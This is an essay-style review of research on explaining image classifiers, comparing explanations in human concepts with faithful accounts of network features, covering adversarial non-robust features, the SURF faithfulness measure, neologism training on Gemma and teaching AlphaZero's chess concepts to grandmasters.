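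The two sets of similarities had a moderate correlation of 0.55. Most of the human dimensions concerned what things are, while those of VGG-16 and four other networks more often concerned what things look like, or a mixture of the two. One of VGG-16's dimensions seemed to stand for animals, but it was also high for cages and mesh, and very low for some pictures of animals. Heat maps and generated images had generally supported the names people gave the network's dimensions. The mismatch became clear only when the researchers compared that dimension with the corresponding human one, picture by picture. Anyone who names a feature from its strongest examples risks mislabeling it in the same way.

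How well networks agree with people also depends on how broad the categories are. In *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) collected people's odd-one-out choices at three levels of abstraction. The percentages below show how often a network made the same choice as most people, where guessing would give 33%.

| Pictures to compare | Original networks | After training on human-like judgements | Agreement among people |
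|---|---|---|---|
| From broadly different categories | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
| From within one category | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |
| On either side of a category boundary | 82–94% for classifiers and networks trained on images with text | Up to 93% | 89% |

The original networks separated categories roughly as people do, but were much worse at identifying which categories belong together. In one network, lizards were close to some plants and fruits, apparently because of similar textures, colours or backgrounds. Distinguishing two waxwings is most like the comparisons within one category, on which all but one of the original networks scored below 58%.

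The third column shows what happened after the researchers trained another network to imitate human choices and used it to adjust the rest. Lizards moved closer to other animals. The adjusted networks also did better in 32 of 40 tests of learning categories from a single example each, so becoming more human-like didn't generally make them less capable. If critics object that networks don't have human concepts, defenders of those concepts have a good reply, which is that we can build networks that do. But this doesn't help someone who needs an explanation of an existing network, because explaining the adjusted network in terms of "animal" wouldn't tell her why the original one confused a lizard with a fruit.

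Making networks larger probably won't be enough to bring them into agreement with people. In *Human alignment of neural network representations* (Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues, 2022), a network's size and design had almost no effect on its agreement with people, while its training images and task mattered much more. The networks represented food and animals well, but not royal or sports-related objects. Some critics of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis argue that common similarity measures give higher scores to wider and deeper networks, which would exaggerate the convergence the hypothesis describes.

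The convergence argument is therefore fairly strong for everyday categories and weaker for the details that separate similar species. We can safely guess from it that a bird network represents "bird", but we still need separate evidence that the network represents "white undertail".

### How much explanations depend on the labels

In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023) tested how much an explanation in familiar concepts depends on the choice of labelled pictures. They used two collections, ADE20k and Pascal, to explain the same network, which sorted photographs into 365 kinds of scene.

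The two collections of labelled pictures often gave very different results. With ADE20k, the main concepts for "hockey arena" were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard. With Pascal, they were plaything and road. The researchers also used Network Dissection to label 123 neurons, and 60 of them got very different names from the two collections. One neuron was labelled as pool tables with ADE20k and as horses with Pascal. The network was the same each time, so the differences can only have come from the labelled pictures.

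Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend explaining a network with labelled pictures that resemble its training pictures. Most networks have no such collection, but bird classifiers do, because CUB has both species and attribute labels for the same photographs. This criticism is therefore weaker for bird classifiers than for scene classifiers.

Their second criticism, which applies directly to birds, is that the concepts in an explanation can be harder to learn than the class they explain. A network that recognises bedrooms by their beds presumably has to learn "bed" before "bedroom", so "bed" should be easier to learn. The researchers compared how well networks could learn concepts and classes using average precision, which measures how well a classifier ranks the right pictures above the wrong ones, adjusted so that common and rare labels were comparable. For CUB, the median score was 65.9% for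 species and 2.3% for concepts. For the scenes, it was 37.5% for classes and 7.6% for concepts. Every concept in one explanation of "bathroom", including "toilet" and "shower", was harder to learn than "bathroom" itself.

It would be surprising if a network reached easy answers through such difficult steps. Still, the comparison isn't quite fair, because the class scores came from networks trained on those classes, while the concept scores came from a linear classifier applied to the activations of a general-purpose network. For the scenes, the researchers also tried activations from a scene classifier and found no significant difference. CUB's attribute labels are also unreliable, and even a network that detected striped bellies perfectly would score badly against wrong labels. These problems probably explain some of the gap between 2.3% and 65.9%, but they are unlikely to explain all of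 it.

### Whether familiar concepts help people

Ramaswamy and colleagues also tested explanations on 125 people, using a study design adapted from HIVE, an earlier framework for evaluating visual explanations. Each participant saw ten photographs. For each one, most participants ticked which concepts were present, and a formula converted the ticks into a score for each of four possible answers. They then guessed which answer the network had given.

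People recognised 71.7% of the concepts in the picture when they had eight to consider, and took about 17 seconds. With 32, they recognised 56.8% and took 46 seconds. The concepts they ticked pointed to the network's answer about 64% of the time in both cases. Another group saw no concepts, only ten example pictures for each answer, and guessed correctly 60.0% of the time in less than 12 seconds. Familiar concepts therefore gave little or no advantage over example pictures.

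Based on this study, the researchers recommend using no more than 32 concepts. That limit is uncertain because nobody did the task with more than 32. It comes largely from a separate question about preferences, in which 82% of participants chose explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts and 6% chose 64. Still, the preference for fewer concepts is clear enough, and the 112 attributes common in work on CUB are far more than most people want to read.

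A defender of human concepts can accept a short list of concepts but object to testing it by whether people can guess the network's answer. A birdwatcher using the network already has its answer and needs to know when to overrule it. Bogani and colleagues tested something closer to this decision, with six concepts and much larger groups. In one study, 363 people sorted emails into legitimate and fraudulent. In the other, 342 people told Le Conte's Sparrows from Savannah Sparrows in CUB photographs. The model was right on eight of the ten items that each person saw.

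| Help from the model | Accuracy on emails | Accuracy on sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Its answer | 81% | 79% |
| Its answer and the concepts it detected | 83% | 82% |
| The same, with concepts the user could change | 83% | 83% |

In the sparrow study, people who saw concepts did significantly better than people without help, while people who saw only the answer did not do significantly better. But the difference between seeing the concepts and seeing only the answer wasn't significant in either study. About a third of the people who could change the concepts never did. Excluding these people raised accuracy in the sparrow study to 86%, and the improvement over seeing only the answer was then barely significant. Bogani and colleagues note that the remaining people may simply have been more motivated, although the same exclusion made no difference in the email study.

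People used the controls sensibly in the sparrow study, changing 33% of the concepts the model had got wrong and only 5% of those it had got right. This is good evidence that people can check a familiar concept against a picture. But the conditions were favourable, because the researchers had chosen photographs in which all six concepts were clearly visible and had checked the labels by hand. A model that was right 80% of the time on its own gained only about three percentage points with human help.

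Correcting a concept doesn't always correct the answer. *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025) tested concept bottleneck models with 12 people with expertise in skin disease and 104 people playing blackjack. In the blackjack games, seeing the concepts made players agree with the model more often and choose better moves. With the more accurate model, players who saw the concepts were 91.0% accurate, compared with 84.6% for those who saw only its suggestions. Players who changed the concepts didn't do significantly better than those who didn't change them.

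The skin specialists made 93 changes to the model's list of concepts, and only 14 altered its diagnosis. The changes generally left the list at least as accurate as before, but mostly didn't improve the diagnoses. Furby and colleagues suggest that the model weighted the concepts differently from how a doctor would. A doctor who corrects "plaque" expects the correction to affect the diagnosis as it would in her own reasoning, but the model's use of the same word doesn't guarantee that it will.

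For people who know less about the subject, the greater danger may be a wrong explanation. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which people classified birds with help from an AI system, and some of the explanations were designed to contradict the pictures. These misleading explanations made people less accurate, especially non-experts. Anyone can compare "yellow belly" with a photograph, but an experienced birder can also check other marks when the explanation doesn't match the bird.

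## The case for reporting whatever the network uses

Suppose a network recognises Cedar Waxwings partly by a fine plumage pattern that no birder has described. An explanation limited to familiar concepts must either omit the pattern or mislabel it. Some researchers find both options unacceptable because they regard an explanation as a claim about the network, which is true only if it describes how the network reached its answer. They also want people to understand the explanation, but they treat that as a separate virtue that can't make up for a false claim.

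This view is common in mechanistic interpretability, the study of networks' internal workings. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) contrasts two approaches. In concept-based interpretability, researchers start with a list of concepts and look for parts of the network that correspond to them. In reverse engineering, they take the network apart first and then try to work out what each part does. An agreement score needs a list of concepts, so it can only cover those that somebody thought to include.

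Sharkey and colleagues consider reverse engineering necessary because networks and people often solve the same problem differently. Image classifiers have identified elephants by skin texture rather than shape, and fish by the fingers of the people holding them. Fingers are a familiar concept, but nobody would expect a network to use them to recognize fish. The case for reporting whatever the network uses therefore holds even if networks have no concepts that people lack, because they may use familiar ones in unexpected ways.

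### Four kinds of usable feature

Freiesleben asks what a network could rely on if it had to tell sweaters from shoes, and lists four possibilities.

| Kind of feature | Example |
|---|---|
| Definitional | The shape that makes something a sweater |
| Predictive, and used by people | Pleats or shoelaces |
| Predictive, but not used by people | A texture typical of sweaters |
| Spurious | A colour or background that goes with sweaters only in this collection of pictures |

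A birder's field marks are predictive features that people use. The branches behind the waxwings in *Less Is More* are harder to classify. A branch is a predictive feature if waxwings perch at the tips of thin branches more than other birds do, and a spurious one if they only happen to do so in CUB's photographs, but the training loss is the same in both cases.

Freiesleben looks for evidence of which kinds of features networks learn. Developers routinely adapt a network trained for one task to another task with little new data. This would not work if the network had learned only spurious features, since those would be useless in the new task.

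There is also evidence that networks learn some human concepts. In a method called testing with concept activation vectors, researchers collect pictures with and without a concept, such as the colour red. They find the direction that best separates the two groups in a layer's activations, then check whether moving along it changes the network's predictions. One network's predictions of "fire engine" depended on red in this way. The result can be ambiguous. If every basketball in the pictures is orange, the direction for "basketball" may be a direction for "orange". The method also requires example pictures of the concept, so researchers can't use it to find a concept that nobody has.

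Freiesleben's main evidence that networks use features people don't is adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a network give a wrong answer. In a well-known case, a network classified a picture of a panda as a gibbon after researchers added noise too faint for people to see. Freiesleben concludes that networks probably learn both human and non-human concepts. He also speculates that, among concepts useful for prediction alone, the ones people don't use far outnumber the ones they do.

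### Training a network on changes people cannot see

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that the faint noise in the panda picture alters features that help to classify ordinary pictures, so the network's mistake is not simply a sign that it is broken.

They define a feature as any function f that turns a picture x into a number. Suppose there are two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, and f averages zero over all the pictures. The feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label:

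E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0,

where E is the average over the pictures. It is robust if it stays useful after the most damaging small change δ to each picture:

E[min y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0, with the minimum taken over all permitted δ.

A non-robust feature is useful on ordinary pictures, but a small change can reverse it. To test whether such features exist, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which they were the only useful ones:

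1. Train an ordinary classifier on correctly labelled pictures.
2. For each training picture, choose a new class, either at random or by a fixed rule that depends on the true class. For example, the rule might turn every dog into a cat.
3. Alter the picture very slightly, so that the classifier assigns it to the new class.
4. Replace the picture's label with the new class. To a person, it is now a picture of a dog with the label "cat".
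5. Train a new network from scratch on these pictures alone, and test it on ordinary pictures with their true labels.

The researchers did this with CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, and with a reduced version of ImageNet. The table shows the new networks' accuracy on ordinary test pictures.

| Training pictures | CIFAR-10 | Reduced ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Originals, with correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
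| Altered, with new classes chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, with new classes chosen by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10% on CIFAR-10. The fixed-rule result is lower than the random-class result but more convincing. With random classes, visible features could still be slightly linked to the new labels, and Ilyas and colleagues cite an analysis that traced a small amount of the accuracy to this. With the fixed rule, the visible features point to the wrong answer, so a network that learned to call anything dog-shaped a cat would get every ordinary dog wrong. To score 43.7%, the new network must have learned something from the faint changes that also occurs in ordinary pictures and indicates their true class.

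Ilyas and colleagues write that, to a classifier, a tail or ears are "no more natural" than any other equally predictive feature. If a network relies on non-robust features, an explanation that mentions only tails and ears will leave out part of what the network uses. They conclude that we can't expect explanations of such a network to be both meaningful to people and faithful. To get both, developers would have to change how they train the network.

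The philosopher Cameron Buckner, in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), accepts that the features in this experiment are useful for predicting labels in natural data and not just quirks of one training set. He suggests that people may miss them because our eyesight is too coarse, or because we can't grasp patterns spread finely over a whole image. Florian Boge, also a philosopher, is more cautious about calling them concepts. According to Freiesleben, Boge thinks networks develop "functional concept proxies", which function as concepts in some inferences without capturing their meaning or their relations to other concepts. Boge still thinks some of these proxies could stand in for scientific concepts that people haven't learned and perhaps can't.

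### How the finding has held up

Later research mostly supports the claim that ordinary classifiers use non-robust features, which small changes can reverse. Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, found faint patterns in the data that help ordinary classifiers but that robust classifiers, which are trained to resist small changes, cannot use. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) extends the claim to medical images. These features can also cause errors on unaltered images. *Natural Jammers* (2026) identifies ordinary test images on which robust networks do better than standard ones, and attributes the standard networks' errors to non-robust features.

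But non-robust features don't account for every adversarial example, as Ilyas and colleagues acknowledged in 2019. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls the examples that don't directly use such features "adversarial bugs".

Researchers disagree more about what the features are. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested whether the features are useful outside ordinary classification. They used another of the 2019 constructions, which adjusts an unrelated picture until a classifier's activations match those for the original. Using an ordinary classifier gives a picture that carries mainly that classifier's non-robust features, while using a robust one gives a picture that carries robust features.

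They then trained networks on these pictures in four ways, only one of which used class labels. Another had the network fill in missing patches. They divided each network's accuracy by the accuracy it reached when trained on the original pictures. On CIFAR-10, this ratio was at least 0.791 for robust features under all four kinds of training. Non-robust features worked well for ordinary classification, but their ratio fell to 0.307 under the worst kind of training. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of training and don't capture what is really in the picture.

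This is a good reason to doubt that non-robust features are undiscovered facts about dogs or birds. It is a weaker reason not to report them, because the networks in this debate are ordinary classifiers, and they use these features even if the features are shortcuts that work only for classifiers.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, offer an explanation that is more troublesome for the argument from unfamiliar concepts. Superposition means that a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so their directions have to overlap. When one feature is active, the features that overlap with it appear slightly active too. If feature i overlaps with a target feature by εᵢ, and an attacker activates it by δᵢ, the target's apparent activation changes by

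Σᵢ δᵢεᵢ.

If 200 features each have an overlap of 0.05 and an activation of 0.1, each contributes 0.005, and together they contribute 1. The attacker can therefore make the network respond as if the target were present by using features that may be unrelated to it.

Gorton and Lewis tested this first in toy networks that represent 100 features with 20 units. Networks with more superposition were generally easier to attack, and training networks to resist attacks reduced superposition. In a real image classifier, a strong attack raised the average number of active sparse-autoencoder features in a late layer from 126 to 351. They couldn't directly change the amount of superposition in the classifier, so they couldn't tell how much of its vulnerability came from superposition.

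They also propose an explanation for the relabelling experiment, in which the faint changes encode overlapping combinations of useful features. Some of those features could be familiar, such as fur or floppy ears. If so, the experiment would still show that networks respond to things people can't see in a picture, but it would no longer be good evidence that networks have concepts people lack.

People may be slightly sensitive to some of the features that networks use. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports that small changes made to mislead networks also influence people. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* reports that people can often anticipate which label a machine will give, though many of its images look like television static or collages rather than faintly altered photographs. However,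 *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* found that agreement between people and networks dropped to near chance after controlling for factors such as the choice of images and of possible answers. Even if people are sensitive to some of these features, it doesn't follow that they could name them or use them to check an explanation.

### Measuring faithfulness

If the network's computation is the standard for an explanation, researchers need a way to compare the two. *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (Kumar and Ahuja, CVPR 2026) uses a surrogate, which is a rule for computing the network's outputs from the explanation alone. If the explanation is faithful, the surrogate's outputs should be close to the network's.

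They study methods that find concepts automatically, as directions in the activations just before the network's last layer. Each concept comes with a number for its importance to each class. Their surrogate is a weighted sum:

ŷᵢ = Σₖ αᵢₖ P(h)ₖ

Here h is the list of activations for a picture, P(h)ₖ is how strongly concept k is present, αᵢₖ is the concept's importance for class i, and ŷᵢ is the resulting score. The surrogate is this simple because it stands for the mental arithmetic a reader has to do to get from the explanation to the answer. A complicated surrogate would reproduce the answer through calculations that no reader could do.

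Kumar and Ahuja call their measure SURF, for Surrogate Faithfulness, and compute errors over all the classes. One version averages the errors in the scores. The other converts the scores to probabilities and takes half the sum of the absolute differences. If a network gives Cedar Waxwing a probability of 0.8 and Bohemian Waxwing 0.2, while the surrogate gives each 0.5, the error is ½(0.3 + 0.3) = 0.3. The surrogate has assigned 30% of the probability to a different class than the network did.

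Nobody knows the true faithfulness of most explanations, which makes a measure of faithfulness hard to test. Kumar and Ahuja therefore constructed explanations whose order of faithfulness they knew in advance. The perfect one consisted of the last layer's own weights. In another, they kept the concepts but randomized their importances. In the worst, they randomized both. A sound measure should give the perfect explanation a perfect score and the others progressively worse scores.

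The table compares SURF with the measures that came with two earlier methods, ICE and ConceptSHAP, on an object classifier. The earlier measures show how often the surrogate's top answer matched the network's, so higher is better, while SURF shows the error in the surrogate's probabilities, so lower is better.

| Explanation | ConceptSHAP's measure | ICE's measure | SURF error |
|---|---|---|---|
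| Perfect | 9.0% | 100% | 0.000 |
| Random importances | 9.0% | 100% | 0.862 |
| Random concepts and importances | 97.6% | 3.3% | 0.883 |

ICE's measure failed because its surrogate never uses the importances, so randomizing them didn't change the score. ConceptSHAP's measure rated the completely random explanation far above the perfect one. ConceptSHAP's surrogate contains a small neural network with about a million adjustable numbers, and Kumar and Ahuja object that a surrogate this complex puts a burden on the reader that the measure doesn't count.

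The test favored SURF because the perfect explanation had the same form as SURF's surrogate, which guaranteed it a perfect score. But the other two measures are still untrustworthy, since a measure shouldn't favor random concepts or leave out half of the explanation.

Kumar and Ahuja then used SURF to evaluate seven methods, allowing each five concepts per class. A sparse autoencoder did best on the object classifier, with an error of 0.195, so about a fifth of the probability was still in the wrong place. The method with the next lowest error, 0.384, matched the network's top answer 99.7% of the time, so a developer who checked only the top answers would have thought it nearly perfect. ICE, which had an error of 0.628, finds concepts by applying non-negative matrix factorisation to activations. Kondapaneni and colleagues used the same technique to condense their attribution maps of birds.

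In another task, a network estimated people's ages from their faces. The sparse autoencoder's explanation differed from the network's estimates by 3.67 years on average, and the only other method that could handle the task differed by 32.6. Kumar and Ahuja conclude that none of the seven methods is faithful. When given more concepts, four of the methods improved only marginally or got worse on at least one of the two errors.

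All of this concerns the last layer, where the network only adds up weighted activations. SURF can't yet measure explanations of earlier layers, because their relationship to the output isn't a simple sum. We might learn from a faithful account of the last layer that a certain direction contributed most to "Cedar Waxwing", but not how the network computed that direction from the pixels.

### Why deleting a concept is a doubtful test

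Many researchers test faithfulness by deletion instead. They remove a concept that the explanation calls important and measure how much the network's performance suffers.

Kumar and Ahuja consider such tests unreliable, partly because it is often unclear how to delete a concept without changing others. One method they discuss covers the relevant pixels with grey. Doing this to a Cedar Waxwing's yellow belly would give the bird a grey belly, which is a field mark of the Bohemian Waxwing. A change in the network's answer could then mean that it had relied on the yellow or that it had responded to the grey.

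The altered picture may also be unlike anything in the network's training data. Networks can behave unpredictably on such inputs, so the result may reveal little about how they handle real photographs. The same problem arises when researchers set a concept's activation to zero, because the remaining activations may form a combination that no real photograph produces.

These are good reasons to be careful about deleting something, but they don't make every intervention worthless. The change Stevens and colleagues produced, from Blue Jay to a similar bird without the blue, is too specific to have likely resulted from random disruption.

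### Faithful to which claim?

Researchers who agree that explanations should be faithful can still disagree about which ones are. Shanklin and colleagues examined eight measures for explanations that score or select parts of an input, and found that the measures are based on different interpretations of what an explanation means. Some test whether the parts marked as important were enough for the answer or were needed for it. Others test whether the importance scores predict how the output will change.

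Shanklin and colleagues call faithfulness "incompletely specified" because the word doesn't specify which of these claims an explanation makes. They argue that people have to decide that based on what the explanation is for.

Their main example is a notice that tells someone why a lender refused them a loan. American law requires lenders to give the principal reasons, and researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a way to select them when a model makes the decision. Suppose the notice has room for two reasons, and four things raised an applicant's risk score:

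- A short credit history and heavy use of available credit raised it by 4, but only because they occurred together.
- Missed payments raised it by 3.
- Recent credit inquiries raised it by 2.5.

The bank's method divides a joint effect equally, so credit history and credit use get 2 each, and the notice lists missed payments and inquiries instead. Yet correcting the credit-use figure alone would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either item on the notice. If that figure contained a clerical error, the applicant would have no reason to check it.

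The notice is accurate if "principal reasons" means the factors with the largest shares of responsibility, but misleading if it means the factors whose correction would help most. Such notices are meant partly to help people improve their applications and correct errors. Shanklin and colleagues think this purpose counts against the bank's ranking, but they don't claim that it settles the matter.

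The choice of comparison matters too. They argue that a refused applicant should be compared with someone who only just qualified, because the notice should explain why this application fell short. Explaining how a network classified a bird also requires a comparison. A yellow belly helps explain why the network answered "Cedar Waxwing" rather than "Bohemian Waxwing", but probably has little to do with why it didn't answer "Common Eider".

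This weakens any claim that faithfulness is a purely technical standard, independent of what people want to know. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, still lists evaluation among the field's open problems. But human purposes affect faithfulness through the choice of question the explanation answers. Once people have chosen the question, the answer depends on how the network behaves, whereas an agreement score also depends on what an annotator outlined.

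### When nobody can follow the explanation

Critics can point out that faithfulness alone is easy to achieve. Kumar and Ahuja observe that the most faithful explanation of a model is the model itself. A printout of all its weights would be completely accurate, but nobody would learn anything from it. A short explanation can also be faithful and useless. The perfect explanation in Kumar and Ahuja's test used one concept for each class, the last layer's own direction for that class. For a waxwing, it would amount to "the network answered Cedar Waxwing because its Cedar Waxwing direction was active".

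The objection is correct, but it only shows that faithfulness isn't enough. Defenders of the position can agree, since they regard legibility as a separate virtue. Kumar and Ahuja themselves recommend assessing how well people can interpret an explanation alongside its SURF score. Defenders object to treating an explanation as true because it is easy to follow.

People can also come to understand explanations made of concepts they don't already have, though the objection tends to assume they can't. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding by what it allows people to do. Someone understands a network's decision-making if they can use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on new inputs, or to achieve another practical goal, such as controlling it. One of their examples is a small network that learned modular addition, the arithmetic we use on a clock face. It used a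 method based on Fourier transforms, which represents numbers as waves, rather than carrying digits. The researchers hadn't expected this method, but they came to understand it afterwards. They would have missed it if they had looked only for the steps that people use.

By this definition, a developer can understand something about entry 9,114 of a sparse autoencoder's dictionary without having a word for it. She can look at the photographs that activate it, predict what the network will do with new ones, and judge how well she understands the entry by how often she is right.

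A birdwatcher with one photograph can't do any of this, so the objection is stronger for her. But a faithful explanation can still help her if it shows how much is missing. Suppose "Cedar Waxwing" received a score of 10, with 4 points from a yellow-belly feature and 6 from features that nobody has named. If the explanation used only familiar concepts, it would be "yellow belly", and she might think that checking the belly was enough. If she also knew about the other 6 points, she would realise that she couldn't check most of what produced the score. The score can be divided this simply only in the last layer, where the contributions add up.

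## The case for teaching people the network's concepts

In the last example, 6 of the 10 points for "Cedar Waxwing" came from features that nobody had named. Some researchers think we should name such features and teach people what the names mean. Birders already learn from each other similarly. A beginner may not notice wing bars until someone shows her a few, but afterwards she can find them on species she has never seen. If people can keep extending their vocabulary, a mismatch between a network's features and human concepts is a reason to learn new concepts rather than leave those features out of the explanation.

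### Two overlapping sets of concepts

Been Kim, a researcher at Google DeepMind, pictures human concepts (H) and machine concepts (M) as overlapping sets. In the waxwing network from *Less Is More*, "yellow belly" seems to lie in the overlap. The white undertail, which the network apparently doesn't detect, would belong to H alone. A plumage pattern that the network used and no birder had described would belong to M alone.

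*We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) proposes coining new words for concepts outside the overlap. One of its examples is a move that the Go program AlphaGo made in its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, which surprised people who knew how top players usually play. The move may have followed a general pattern that people haven't yet worked out.

A new word has to be specific enough to be informative and general enough to be worth remembering. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim point out that a word for the exact position of the chairs around one table would rarely be used, while "thing" is used constantly but conveys little. Similarly, they think a complete record of a network's arithmetic is too detailed and a list of its inputs and outputs is too coarse. The learner also has to be able to grasp the concept the word names, which they explain with psychologist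 Lev Vygotsky's idea of what a learner can do with help but not alone.

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim distrust familiar names even for concepts in the overlap between human and machine concepts. In 2017, OpenAI reported a "sentiment neuron", a single unit whose activation tracked fairly well whether text was positive or negative. Researchers want to find human-like concepts in networks, so a label like this invites confirmation bias. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim would call this unit's concept "sentimentₘ", with an M for "machine", as a reminder that it probably differs from human sentiment in ways nobody has worked out yet. The same precaution might have helped with VGG-16's "animal" dimension, which was also high for cages and mesh. But a new label is only useful if someone then investigates the difference, and one that still contains the word "sentiment" may be a weak reminder.

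### Training a new word

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim tried out their proposal on Gemma, a language model from Google. A language model converts each word in a prompt into a list of numbers, called the word's embedding. Their method gives the model one more word:

1. Add a new entry w to the model's vocabulary, with its own embedding.
2. Write prompts that use w in ordinary sentences.
3. Pair each prompt x with a response y⁺ that has the intended quality and a response y⁻ that lacks it.
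4. Adjust the embedding of w to reduce the average of a loss L(x, y⁺, y⁻), which falls as the model becomes more likely to give y⁺ and less likely to give y⁻.

The rest of the model stays frozen, so it behaves exactly as it did before when a prompt doesn't contain the new word. The word comes to mean whatever distinguishes the two sets of responses.

Two of the three new words taught Gemma a human concept. One replaced "ensure" in requests for answers of a certain length. Gemma never met the requested length with the ordinary word, but often did with the new one. The other was a request for variety. When Gemma guessed a number from 1 to 9, it chose 5 and 7 so often that 100 guesses had only about a 20% chance of including the right number. The new word raised that chance substantially.

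The third word was meant to teach people Gemma's concept of a good answer. The researchers had Gemma score several of its own answers to each question, then trained the word on the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. With the new word in place of "good", a request for an "extremely good" answer produced effusive prose, while a request for an "extremely not good" one produced a refusal. Gemma gave the two kinds of answer average scores of 3.8 and 3.2 out of 5, respectively. People can learn something from this about which answers Gemma rates highly, but the researchers didn't test whether anyone had.

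Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, tested the method more thoroughly on a later version of Gemma. They trained words for seven simple qualities, such as flattery or brevity, and measured how far each word moved Gemma from its usual answers towards the training examples:

share of the gap closed = (score with the word − usual score) / (score of the examples − usual score)

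They also asked Gemma what its new words meant, and it could often describe them, although nobody had trained it on definitions. For the word trained on wrong answers, its reply included the phrase "a lack of complete, coherent, or meaningful answers". Since such a description might be invented, the researchers put it into the prompt in place of the word and measured its effect on Gemma's answers, a method they call plug-in evaluation. The long descriptions in the table are summaries that a stronger model wrote from Gemma's replies to a questionnaire.

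| Quality | New word | Long description | Best single synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Frequent use of the word "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Average of all seven | 92% | 83% | 39% |

These were all human concepts already. The closest to a machine concept was a word for answers that another model, Gemini, would assign a higher probability. Gemma gave such answers 67% of the time when prompted with the new word, and 28% of the time when given five examples instead. For short answers, the examples worked better than the new word (92% against 74%).

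The experiments show that a language model can learn a new word from examples, but they don't show that a person can. The method also needs a model that takes text as input, but an ordinary bird classifier takes only pictures. To teach someone one of the classifier's features, we would probably have to show them photographs that strongly activate it, similar to what another group of researchers did with chess.

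### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

AlphaZero is a program that learned chess by playing against itself. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that many human chess concepts can be predicted from its activations, although it never saw a human game. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for concepts that only AlphaZero had and tried to teach them to four grandmasters. Schut's doctoral thesis, *How Machine Learning Models Encode Knowledge* (2025), describes the method in detail.

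The researchers began with positions where a new concept seemed likely to matter. They generated 1,308 games and compared two late versions of AlphaZero, both stronger than any human player. They kept 3,974 positions in which the two versions chose different moves and the difference mattered according to the stronger version's evaluation.

In each position, AlphaZero's search produces a preferred line of play and several worse ones. The researchers looked for a direction v in the network's activations that was more active along the preferred line. If z⁺ₜ stands for the activations after t moves of the preferred line and z⁻ₜ for those after t moves of a worse one, they solved

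minimise ‖v‖₁, subject to v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t.

Minimising ‖v‖₁, the sum of the absolute values of v's entries, favours directions that involve few neurons.

They checked the method on chess themes people had already labelled. On average, at least 90% of the constraints held in positions the method hadn't used. Pushing AlphaZero's activations towards a theme's direction could also improve its play on puzzles with that theme, which is evidence that the direction has a functional role.

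Many of the directions found this way would represent known ideas, or apply to only one position, so the researchers filtered them twice.

To test whether each concept could be taught, Schut and colleagues collected positions that exemplified it. They then looked for a "student", an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the finished version on the best move in fewer than 20% of those positions. They trained the student on some of the positions and tested it on the rest. Schut reports that choosing students by this rule removed 97.6% of the concepts.

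**Novelty.** They recorded AlphaZero's activations on 17,184 positions from its own games and the same number from human games, then found a set of basic directions for each collection. They kept a concept only if the directions from AlphaZero's games reconstructed it with less error than those from human games. This test removed a further 27.1%.

The novelty filter compares human games with AlphaZero's, so a concept that grandmasters know but rarely get to use could still pass. Schut acknowledges that novelty is partly subjective, because a new chess idea is usually related to older ones.

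Each grandmaster then solved four puzzles on each of three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's calculations for those puzzles, and solved new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

In total, the grandmasters solved 13 of 52 puzzles before and 24 after. The fourth grandmaster improved by one puzzle. Performance improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two.

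In one puzzle, AlphaZero moved a bishop to a square from which a pawn could chase it away. The pawn's advance weakened the opponent's king, which made a later queen sacrifice possible. The grandmaster had moved the bishop straight to the square where AlphaZero's bishop would retreat, but called AlphaZero's move "clever" after seeing the calculations. On puzzles for this concept, success rose from zero out of four to two.

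Schut reports an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, which looks too small. If performance improved on eight concepts and worsened on two, and the gains were whole puzzles adding up to 11, the standard error should be at least 0.3. The average gain would still be more than twice that, but results from four people are weak evidence, and Schut calls the study only a proof of concept.

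A more serious limitation is that nobody tested the grandmasters on a concept they hadn't studied. They may simply have got used to looking for moves that a chess engine would play. Schut doubts that this explains much, because players at this level already work with engines all the time. But AlphaZero's students also improved on random positions after training on a single concept, so they did learn something general. Concept training still helped the students more than training on random positions did, but the researchers had no such comparison for the grandmasters.

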